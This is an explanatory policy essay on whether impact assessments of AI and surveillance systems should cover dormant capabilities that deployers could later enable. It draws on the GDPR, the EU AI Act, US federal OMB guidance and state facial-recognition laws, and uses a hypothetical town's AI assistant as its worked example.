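# Should AI risk assessments cover dormant capabilities that a deployer could switch on later?

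## What a risk assessment covers and what counts as a dormant capability

A risk assessment of an AI or surveillance system is a written study of the harms the system may cause and of ways to limit them. Many laws call it an impact assessment. The deployer is the organisation that will use the system, such as a police force, a city or a company, and it normally writes the assessment before use begins. The assessment usually covers the use that the deployer has approved, such as cameras that count cars or software that drafts letters. But the product supplied by the provider, the organisation that makes or sells it, can often do more than that, and deployers sometimes start using the extra functions months or years later. If the first assessment ignores these functions, the deployer may approve a system whose worst risks come later, but trying to cover them all may leave the assessment with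 no natural end.

### Who writes the assessment and what it decides

The European Union's general law on personal data, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) wherever processing personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Systematic, large-scale monitoring of public places always requires one. The body that decides why and how to process the data, which for a purchased system is usually the deployer, must finish the DPIA before processing starts and must take advice from its data protection officer if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will process. The DPIA must describe the planned processing and its purposes, evaluate whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks,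 and set out measures to address them.

The first reader of a risk assessment is the official who must decide whether the project goes ahead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, drew up a standard form, the *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The form ends in one of four decisions: abandon the processing, consult the regulator, proceed, or proceed once the deployer has met stated conditions. The deployer must consult the regulator if it cannot reduce a high risk to an acceptable level. The regulator then has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. Deployers need not use the form and may follow any method of risk analysis they prefer, according to the EDPB's announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

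Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to write a separate document, the fundamental rights impact assessment, before first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm those groups may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs. They must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market. These obligations do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

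Both laws start from the planned use. A DPIA covers the "envisaged" processing, and an Article 27 assessment covers use in line with the system's "intended purpose". Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This can be much wider than the use the buyer has approved. If a provider advertises ten functions, all ten are arguably part of the intended purpose, even if the buyer wants only one. Article 3 also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 27 does not use that term, but it requires deployers to consider the provider's information when they list the risks.

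The EDPB's form leaves some room for functions outside the plan. It separates the purposes of the processing from "secondary or compatible uses", and it includes a field for the deployer to state what the assessment leaves out and why. One table covers threats from the processing as planned, and another covers malfunctions, accidents, unlawful acts and other departures from the default. A lawful, deliberate decision to switch on another function two years later fits neither table well. A careful deployer could record that possibility on the form, but it is also possible to complete every field without mentioning it.

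### Capability, function, purpose and use

Much of the disagreement about scope comes from words that people use interchangeably, most of all *function*. *Modeling the Realization and Execution of Functions and Functional Requirements* (2020), a paper on software design, collects definitions from the engineering literature and reports that writers use the word widely but rarely define it. Some of the definitions equate a thing's function with its purpose. That doesn't work here, because one object can serve many purposes. The paper gives the example of a stone, which can be a weapon, a meat-cutter or a brick in a wall.

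*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay by the researcher Arif Kornweitz for the AI Now Institute, uses the example of a gate system that controls workers' access to company grounds. Such a system might have a badge reader and a camera.

- A **capability** is something the system can do. This one can read a badge, film the person who carries it and note the time.
- A **function** is something that the vendor or deployer has set the system up to do, such as opening the gate for any badge on a list.
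- The **purpose** is the reason for having the system, which is to keep strangers off the site.
- The **use** is what actually happens. If a supervisor begins to read the gate's log to find out who came in late, the use has changed, although nobody has touched the equipment.

Designers do not always have a purpose for each thing they build in. The Essence of Software's *The role of purposes* describes designers who assemble many functions and ask only whether the whole meets users' needs, so much of the functionality is poorly targeted or unnecessary. Users also find uses that no designer planned. Cardinale and Runde, in *From Dishwashing to Dishwasher Cooking*, study people who cook food in their dishwashers, and call such discoveries "user innovations in function". A dishwasher's manual would have been a poor guide to that capability, and the same may be true of an AI system's manual.

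### Unused, unlockable and latent capabilities

A dormant capability is anything a system can do, or that someone could readily make it do, outside its current approved use. Whether a capability is dormant depends on the deployer's decision as well as on the system, so the same function can be dormant in one city and in daily use in another. How much effort counts as "readily" is a matter of judgement. With enough money, engineers could add face recognition to almost any camera, and an assessment that counted every such project would never be complete.

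An *unused* capability is a working function that the deployer already has but doesn't use, like the transcription button in a video-meeting program that nobody in the office presses. A user can turn the function on without buying anything or asking permission, unless an administrator has hidden the button.

An *unlockable* capability needs one further step: a changed setting, a licence, an update, a new data connection or some further training. For example, cameras that read number plates to work out parking fees could look for wanted cars once someone connected them to a police list. Different parties control these steps. The deployer's administrator changes settings and usually makes the data connections, while the vendor sells licences and sends out updates. An update can give users a new function without any decision by the deployer.

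A *latent* capability is one that an AI model has but that ordinary use and simple tests do not show. An early language model might fail an arithmetic problem when asked only for the answer, but solve it when told to write out the steps. Sometimes a user needs only better wording to find such an ability. In other cases it takes further training, and then it matters who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

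Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions from the academic literature and from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them don't clearly separate a model from a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On this definition, most of the locks a deployer can see, such as menus, licence checks and content filters, belong to the system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can build a different system around the same model without those locks. Only the provider can do this if it keeps the weights on its own computers, but anyone with suitable equipment can if the provider publishes them.

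Components outside the model can elicit an ability as well as suppress it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court found the developers at fault because their system's own components had elicited the output from the underlying model.

### When a change becomes function creep

People who worry about dormant capabilities usually worry about function creep, the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had analysed it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...".

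Under that definition, the change must be transformative, so a faster version of the same camera does not qualify. It must also be imperceptible, meaning that each step looks like a little more of the same, although together the steps produce a different kind of system. It is contestable because people could reasonably have objected had they noticed. In the abstract of a preprint of the article, Koops says that creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as one that requires discussion. If a city openly debates face recognition and then votes for it, the change is not creep, even if it is unwise.

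Kornweitz thinks this still makes creep look too much like an exception. Kornweitz argues that face recognition and other algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed", and that calling a new use a deviation assumes somebody had the right to decide the proper use. This goes too far as a claim about every algorithmic system, since a sensor that counts cars has few other uses. It fits general-purpose AI systems much better, because the EU AI Act defines them by their "capability to serve a variety of purposes".

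Kornweitz also describes a case in which a possible use had effects even though no system had changed. The United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Kornweitz reports fear but no reprisals, so the case is weak evidence of harm, but it does show that people may react to what they believe a system could do. An assessment that covered only the approved use would miss these reactions.

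Function creep can take two forms. A deployer can find a new purpose for an old function, as the supervisor did with the gate log, or add a new function for an old purpose. For example, the company might install face recognition at the gate to stop workers from lending each other badges. The aim is still to keep strangers out, but the company now processes biometric data on everyone who walks in. Prins, de Vries and colleagues (2011), in the Dutch collection *Function creep en privacy*, similarly distinguish between adding functions to a system built for something else and linking systems or data meant for different functions.

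*Data Repurposing through Compatibility* (2023) argues that a change of data or algorithm can amount to repurposing even when the computer's task stays the same, and that such a change should then be tested for compatibility with the original purpose. A change might fail the test if, for example, it goes against people's reasonable expectations or uses specially protected kinds of data. Face recognition at the gate could raise both concerns.

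A new purpose is harder for an assessor to spot than a new function, which tends to leave a trace such as an invoice, a changed setting or an entry in an update log. A new purpose may leave no trace, because staff use the same function as before. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employee who starts using Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, to screen job applications. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A lawyer quoted in the article calls this a potential "massive time bomb", since companies might become providers without realising it.

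### A town buys an AI assistant

In a hypothetical case, a town buys a general AI assistant to draft replies to residents' letters. A clerk pastes in a letter, the assistant writes a draft, and the clerk corrects and sends it. The council has approved only that use, but the product has eight other functions.

| Function | State on delivery | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images, including photographs and scans | On | Any clerk |
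| Transcribing speech | On | Any clerk |
| Translating documents | On | Any clerk |
| Searching the web | Off | The town's administrator |
| Remembering users and their earlier conversations | Off | The town's administrator |
| Querying town databases | Needs a data connection | The town's administrator |
| Analysing spreadsheets by running program code | Needs a dearer licence | The vendor, once the town pays |
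| Sending messages without a clerk's approval | Due in a later update | The vendor |

The first three are unused capabilities and the other five are unlockable. The underlying model may also have latent capabilities, which aren't on any list. For example, it might be able to guess a resident's age, health or first language from the wording of a letter, though nobody at the town has thought to ask whether it can.

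Some of the changes the town could make look minor. If clerks scan handwritten letters so that the assistant can read them, they add a function but keep the purpose. If a manager asks the assistant to pick out the residents who complain most, the purpose is new, but the assistant still uses only the function the council approved. Connecting it to the housing and tax databases could change both.

There are three positions on how much of this the town should assess before the first clerk logs in. The first is to assess just the drafting of replies, because that is the only use the town has approved. The second is to assess everything someone could readily make the assistant do, whether or not the town plans to use it that way. The third is to assess the drafting now and do a new assessment each time somebody switches on another function or puts an existing one to a new purpose.

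## The case for assessing only the approved use

If the town assesses only the drafting of replies, its assessor has a definite job. They can read a sample of letters, watch the clerks correct the drafts, and find out what happens when a bad draft reaches a resident. One argument for stopping there is that harm depends on context, so nobody can judge whether an intrusion is justified without knowing its purpose. A general tool also has so many possible uses that an assessor who tried to cover them all would examine none of them well. Finally, assessing an unapproved use may look like permitting it.

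### Why the assessor needs a purpose

Suppose the town's assistant mishears one word in fifty when it transcribes speech. A clerk dictating a memo will hardly mind, but it could do serious harm if a social worker relied on the transcript of an interview with a child. A test of the transcription function alone would give the same error rate in both cases. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call it a "framing trap" to evaluate a system without the people and institutions around it. They think the trap is hard to avoid when evaluating a general-purpose model by itself.

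Wang and colleagues make an exception for a few capabilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. They would accept rules about the technology itself on three conditions: rules about its use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and the rule does more good than harm. Their examples include help with making biological weapons and sexual images of real people made without consent. They also mention face recognition, which some American states and cities have banned. A defender of the narrow assessment can reply that lawmakers and providers should deal with such capabilities. That seems right for biological weapons. But the reply is less convincing for face recognition where no law bans it, because the deployer then decides whether to switch it on.

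An assessor can't judge necessity or proportionality in a DPIA without knowing the purpose. Processing is necessary if no less intrusive method would do the same job, and proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains. For example, a town's traffic camera might keep its footage for 30 days. If the purpose is to count cars, the town doesn't need to keep the footage that long, because it could delete each frame once the software has counted. If the purpose is to investigate hit-and-run accidents, 30 days might be reasonable, because victims may take days to come forward.

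If a dormant capability has no stated purpose yet, an assessor could assume one, such as connecting the town's assistant to the tax database to find fraud. But the result would depend on details that nobody has settled, like whose records the assistant could search and whether an official would check each match. The town would have to redo the assessment once it had a real plan. Still, some conclusions don't depend on the plan. If clerks could reach the tax records through the assistant, anyone who stole a clerk's password might reach them too.

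### Purpose in European law

The GDPR requires organisations to have "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" for collecting personal data. One data protection impact assessment (DPIA) may cover several similar operations with similar high risks, so a city could assess forty identical cameras together. A DPIA does not have to cover functions that the deployer has no plans to use.

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes both its task and the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider has in mind. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk under Article 6, both based on its use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs an outside body to check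 it. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications and software that scores exams. The town's assistant would probably not be high-risk if it were used to draft replies about potholes, but it could be if it were used to sort job applications.

The Act's rules depend on more than purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the Act now bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Such images are one of the cases for which Wang and colleagues would consider rules about the technology.

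The amendment that postponed most of the high-risk rules, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports, six days before many of them were due to begin. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the delay was meant to give policymakers time to prepare standards, tools and guidelines. The Commission had originally proposed an earlier start if these were ready sooner. The Commission's page and a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), together give these dates:

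| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans, including the ban on social scoring | February 2025 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
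| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Because Article 27 assessments are among the postponed duties, there is no record yet of how well they work.

### Purpose in the US federal rules

The US federal government already has a purpose-based system. Its main document is memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. The memo replaced one from the Biden administration, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that it kept the earlier requirement for impact assessments. M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the government's personnel agency issued guidance on applying it to hiring.

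Under the OMB memo, a use of AI is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to a job. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including many in hiring and policing, unless an official documents why a particular use is not. Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must complete an impact assessment with these contents:

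- the intended purpose and the expected benefit
- whether the data and the model are fit for that purpose
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harm
- the costs and expected savings
- a schedule for reassessment, and a procedure for reassessing after significant modifications
- comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help to develop the system
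- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

OMB tells agencies in its memo to keep risk management for an AI system "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". The memo lists inappropriate repurposing among the sources of risk and counts a significant change of purpose as a significant modification, but an agency does not have to examine a function that it has no plans to use. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations.

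### Uses without end

The town's assistant has eight functions besides drafting. Each can be on or off, which gives 256 combinations, and clerks could use most of them for many different purposes. Nobody would assess all of these, so a wide assessment needs a rule for choosing among them. The narrow assessment has a simple rule, which is to assess what the council has approved.

In a related argument about regulation, Wang and colleagues argue that rules covering a general-purpose model in every use tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can write children's stories with unsuitable content, legal documents that contain invented facts or expose a client's secrets, and computer code with security holes. A rule that covers all these uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. It is left with mostly technical criteria, such as the amount of computing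 power used in training, which is a poor guide to harm. A limit on computing power could catch a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation but needs little computing power.

Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are harder to test than systems built for one task. A single-task system has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, so different testers can repeat the same test and compare results. A general-purpose model has no such target, and its behaviour can change a great deal with the wording of a request or with further training. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They recommend that regulators generally target uses and consequences instead.

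One of the paper's four authors, Solon Barocas, works at Microsoft Research. The view therefore has support inside a company that sells general-purpose assistants, although the paper does not state Microsoft's policy.

The argument is weaker when applied to deployers. Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with rules for models, written by people who don't know where the models will be used. The town knows its clerks, databases and residents, so its assessor can use real details to consider what would happen if clerks searched the web for people who write in. The argument is weaker still for conventional surveillance products. Wang and colleagues themselves say that the possible harms of a task-specific system are known, or at least foreseeable, to both the developer and the deployer. For example, a number-plate camera has a limited list of features that a city can read.

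A defender could reply that listing a tool's functions doesn't show how each would be used. Clerks could use the translation function for a letter about bins or for an asylum seeker's statement, and one line about "translation" would cover neither properly. An assessor with ten days for one function would also have little more than a day for each of nine, including the drafting that clerks will do every morning. This is a good reason to spend most of the time on the approved use, but it doesn't rule out spending an hour on the others. A short entry might be enough for the town to decide to keep a function switched off.

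To keep its rules manageable, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo on buying AI, generally excludes common word processors in which AI only suggests text or corrects spelling. Without some such limit, the rules would cover a large share of ordinary office software.

### Whether an assessment looks like permission

The EDPB's form ends with a single decision on whether to proceed, and OMB requires an official to sign that they accept the risk. If one document covered drafting, translation and a link to the tax database, and ended with a decision to proceed, a manager who read it two years later might think the council had approved all three.

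This is the weakest argument for the narrow assessment, because it depends on a guess about how officials behave. Even if the assessment marked the other two "not approved", a manager in a hurry might miss the note or argue that most of the work was already done. But it is just as plausible that the note would help prevent misuse, because a clerk could cite the written refusal when a manager wants the tax link switched on.

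### Who writes the purpose statement

Assessing only the approved use depends on an honest statement of purpose, which the deployer usually writes. A police force could buy cameras that can recognise faces, give their purpose as "traffic management", and receive an assessment that covers only traffic.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put OMB's practices in place for their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at one of its laboratories, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment, so its reasons are unknown.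 The change may have been right, since an office assistant that summarises meetings makes no decisions about anyone's rights. But staff could use the same assistant to screen job applicants, and the department no longer has to write an impact assessment in which a reviewer might raise that possibility.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants agencies to use the high-impact label less often in hiring. Its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* describes agencies as "overly cautious" about the standard. Its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), advises that résumé-screening software is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and decides on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for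 more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be labeled high-impact.

OPM describes its test as "functional, not formal", meaning that agencies must look at what actually justifies a decision. If officials accept the software's output without checking the documents, the use is high-impact regardless of how the agency classifies it on paper. When agencies decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, OMB also requires them to publish a summary of the decision, and a chief AI officer can reverse it at any time.

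European law limits narrow drafting in other ways. Under the AI Act, the provider sets the intended purpose, so a buyer cannot narrow it. A DPIA covers only the processing it assesses, so if the police force started searching for faces, its traffic assessment would not satisfy the GDPR.

All of these safeguards require somebody to compare the stated purpose with what staff do. OPM leaves each agency to make its own determination, and its test relies on the "documented workflow", which the agency also writes. Vendor documents give a reviewer an independent source to check against. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, later White House guidance tells agencies to obtain user guides, acceptable use policies and model descriptions from AI vendors. A reviewer who compared the user guide with the purpose statement would at least see which functions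 the agency had left out.

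## The case for assessing what the system could be made to do

Supporters of a wider assessment want the assessor to cover a system's dormant capabilities from the start, so that a later reviewer doesn't have to find them in the vendor's user guide. They argue that the public has the most power over a system just before its officials buy it. Once staff have the system, adding a use costs little and meets little resistance. The vendor knows what the product can do, but the body that approves the purchase often doesn't. If the assessment leaves out dormant capabilities, that body approves them without having examined them.

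### Bargaining before the contract

Before the town signs a contract for its AI assistant, the council can refuse to buy it or attach conditions, such as a promise from the vendor that no update will switch on a new function without the town's consent. Two years later, the clerks will depend on the assistant for their daily work, and the vendor will know that the town is unlikely to leave.

A buyer can also bargain for information before signing a contract. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, tells them in *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* not to sign contracts for proprietary AI unless they are confident that people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about it. An agency that signs first may have to rely on the vendor's goodwill to get that information.

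One objection is that a small town has little power over a company that sells the same assistant to thousands of offices. The town also knows least about the product before using it, and can bargain again when the contract ends. Washington State's law on government use of face recognition treated renewal as a second chance, exempting agencies with a contract in force on 1 July 2021 from the new rules until they renewed or extended it.

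But the council's power over its own staff doesn't depend on the size of the vendor. The council can tell the town's administrator to keep web search off and to ask for a vote before turning it on. It can also refuse the money, which is much harder once the town has spent it. So the claim about leverage is more convincing for the public's control of its officials than for the town's control of a software company.

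### Why a further use is easy

A department normally needs a budget, a supplier and approval to get a new system, but it may need none of these to use another function of a system it already has. San Diego's police, for example, later used streetlight cameras that the city had presented as a way to save energy and study traffic. BriefCam, a video-analysis program that French police bought, came with a face recognition option.

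An official document can make switching on a dormant capability look like a small change. In its *Facial Recognition Accountability Report* (2024), the Brighton Police Department in Colorado wrote that it "will activate" face recognition within Lumen, an investigative application from LexisNexis. Residents might be less alarmed to hear that the police were activating a feature than that they were buying a face recognition system, although the effect on people in the photographs could be the same.

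Brighton is also evidence against the claim that further uses meet little resistance. Colorado law required the police to write the report before they used the function. Washington's law goes further by requiring an agency to seek public comment, consult the community and adopt an updated report before it uses the technology for a new purpose. Some further uses are also expensive. The town would have to buy a higher-priced licence before its assistant could analyse spreadsheets, and somebody would have to build the connection to the tax database.

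Someone could accept that adding a further use takes little effort, but object that a wider assessment is unnecessary because the council could forbid every function it has not approved, without studying any of them. This would work well for web search, which the administrator has to switch on, but less well for image reading, transcription and translation, which are already on when the assistant arrives. A clerk who translates a letter may not realise that the council never discussed translation. To enforce the ban, the town would have to find out which functions are on and which of them the administrator can disable, and that is much of the work of listing the capabilities.

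A second use that is easy to add can still be acceptable. Residents who don't speak the town's main language might benefit a great deal from translated letters. The argument supports assessing a function before staff start using it, and the council may well decide to allow it.

### What the vendor knows

The vendor writes the manual, prices each licence and decides what goes into the next update. Councillors may see only a short summary from the department that wants the product. The Administrative Conference of the United States warns that when an agency doesn't own the technology it uses, the agency and the public may have limited access to information about it.

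Vendors want to sell their extra functions and describe many of them in public brochures, so this ignorance is easy to exaggerate. But it may be nobody's job to read the brochure and tell the council what is in it. A department that hopes to use face recognition in a few years may know that its cameras support it, while councillors and residents do not. Washington's law gives this job to the agency, which must describe the service's capabilities in its report and publish the report at least 90 days before putting the service into operation. When it buys the service, the agency must also require vendors to disclose complaints or reports of bias.

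The claim is weaker for general AI models, because the vendor may not know everything the product can do either. A company that builds the town's assistant around another company's model may never have asked whether the model can guess a resident's health from a letter. The town can still get a list of the assistant's functions, but nobody can give it a complete list of the model's latent capabilities.

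### What the council approves

A defender of the narrow assessment can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. The council approved only the drafting of replies, and it didn't permit translation, web search or a link to the tax database just by not mentioning them.

That is correct if approving something means permitting it. But the council's decision also pays for the other functions and puts them within reach of the staff. If a clerk later uses the assistant to search for a resident's old social media posts, the council will have helped make that possible, even though it never allowed it. Supporters of a wider assessment are concerned with approval in this second sense, and they are right that a council should know what it is making possible.

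Under this argument, the assessor may still examine some capabilities less closely than the approved use. For example, if the assessor cannot yet judge whether linking the assistant to the tax database would be proportionate, they can still report that the link is possible, name the person who could create it, and recommend that the council forbid it for now.

### All capabilities or the foreseeable ones

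The wide position has a strong version, in which the assessor should cover everything a system could do, and a bounded version, in which the assessor should cover only the capabilities that a reasonable person could expect somebody to use.

Kornweitz's view that repurposing is normal best supports the strong version, although Kornweitz does not propose assessing every capability. Kornweitz thinks other writers treat function creep as an exception because they assume that designers have good intentions and complete control over a system's effects. The legal scholars Fantin and Vogiatzoglou propose building limits into predictive police software, so that it pauses for a person to decide when a new use may conflict with the original purpose. Kornweitz objects that a pause can also harm people, for example if they can't get a document until the system processes their data.

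Repurposing can also do good. Kornweitz cites a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues as a deliberate use of function creep. The study examined software that scored patients' health risks, using the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients, so the software rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. The researchers discovered this by comparing the scores by race, which was not one of the software's variables.

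If repurposing is normal, an assessor who covers only the approved use is planning for an unusual case. But Kornweitz offers examples and a theory, and does not count how many systems changed their use. Kornweitz also denies that anyone can neatly mark out a system's functions. This is a problem for the strong version of the case, which requires assessors to cover every function, because they cannot do so if nobody can say where a system's functions end.

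Lawmakers in Washington State, Colorado and Vermont have chosen a bounded version of this requirement, limited to capabilities that are reasonably foreseeable. Before a Washington State agency develops, buys or uses a face recognition service, it must describe in a report the service's "reasonably foreseeable capabilities outside the scope of the proposed use". The agency must invite public comment and hold at least three community meetings before finalising the report, then update it every two years. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 24-18-302* contains nearly the same phrase and also applies to agencies that want to continue using a service. Vermont uses the phrase in a law on automated decision systems in general, which requires the state's technology agency to keep an inventory of every such system that the state government develops, uses or buys.

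Suppose a sheriff's office in Washington wants software that compares a suspect's photograph with its own booking photographs. If the product can also search live video, the sheriff has to say so in the report, even if the office doesn't plan to use that feature. Residents can then ask about live video at the meetings. The sheriff doesn't have to mention that a skilled programmer could combine the software with a fleet of drones, unless there is reason to expect someone to do so.

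The law requires only a description of those capabilities. It separately requires the agency to describe the service's potential impacts on civil rights and the steps it will take to prevent unauthorised use. A cautious agency would probably discuss live video in those descriptions too, but a less cautious one could mention it in a single sentence.

Vermont law requires the state's AI inventory to record whether each system "is used or may be used" for independent decisions. In its *Report on AI Inventory*, the Vermont Agency of Digital Services complains that the answer is always yes, because AI systems are generally meant to make some level of decision. The agency would rather record whether a system is capable of taking independent action, and then describe the decisions it makes. It therefore objects to the question's vagueness, but would still record what a system can do.

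"Reasonably foreseeable" is vague too, and officials could argue about what it covers. But some cases are easy when an agency buys a product. If the vendor's price list includes a function, or a neighbouring police force already uses it, the agency can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable use outside a system's intended purpose. Despite the word "misuse", the user need not break a law or act in bad faith. A shop manager who uses a people-counting camera to time employees' breaks may believe that this is allowed.

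The concept can reach a deployer through three articles of the Act:

1. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use.
2. Article 13 requires the provider to explain, in the instructions for use, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which either kind of use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.
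3. Article 27 brings that information into the deployer's own fundamental rights impact assessment.

A town that bought a high-risk system would therefore receive a partial list of dormant capabilities from the company that knows the product best. Towns cannot rely on this yet, because the high-risk duties have not taken effect. The list would also include only the capabilities the provider thought of, and the provider has a commercial reason not to look too hard for them.

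Using a function that the provider advertises is not misuse, even if the buyer has no plans to use it. The function is part of the intended use, so the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate it. None of the three articles helps a town whose assistant is not high-risk.

### Paragraph 12 and products sold for every purpose

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, whether a general assistant is high-risk may depend on how its provider describes it. Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose AI systems and other systems with several purposes. An authority applying it would look at the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documents. If these present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the system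 is high-risk. This applies in particular where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

To exclude a use, a provider has to state the limit clearly and consistently in all of its material, not only in its terms of service. If the terms forbid using the town's assistant to rank job applicants but the sales video shows a manager doing so, the exclusion fails.

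In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper describes paragraph 12 of the draft as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes. The firm thinks this may set a high bar, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public bodies. It also notes that splitting a job among several tools does not avoid the high-risk category under the draft. If one tool summarises applications and another scores the summaries, the authority must consider whether together they shape the decision.

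DLA Piper starts from the view that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. The Commission's draft is harder to reconcile with that view because it makes the provider, supervised by national authorities, responsible for judging whether a system is intended for a high-risk use. The two readings lead to different results when a town starts screening job applicants with a general assistant. Under Article 25, the town takes on a provider's duties only if the new purpose makes the assistant high-risk. If broad marketing had already made it high-risk, those duties would presumably stay with the vendor.

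Paragraph 12 could affect the town even if its clerks used the assistant only to draft letters. If its sales material made the assistant high-risk, the town might have to write an Article 27 assessment for a use that nobody considers dangerous. The assistant's other possible uses would trigger the duty, but the assessment would begin with the process in which the town planned to use it. This seems odd, and the Commission may want to avoid it in the final text.

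The Commission's guidelines were still not final in early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the original deadline of 2 February, and consulted on it until 23 July. It planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) by Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle who has the legal duties when a deployer finds a new use for a system.

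If paragraph 12 survives, many vendors will probably add exclusions to their documents. These would help an assessor, because a sentence such as "do not use this product to assess benefit claims" identifies a use that the vendor can foresee. But the exclusion would not remove the capability, and a clerk could still paste in a benefit claim.

### What the Code of Practice asks of model providers

A third source of support is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which outside experts drafted and the Commission released in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose effects could spread widely through society. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that in practice these are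 models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The chapter comes closer than the American laws to the strong version of a wide assessment, at least for the most serious risks. Before it puts a model on the market, a provider that has signed the Code has to:

- examine four specified dangers, which are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation
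- look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights
- write scenarios of how each risk could come about
- test the model, partly with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour
- decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or somebody later disables a safeguard

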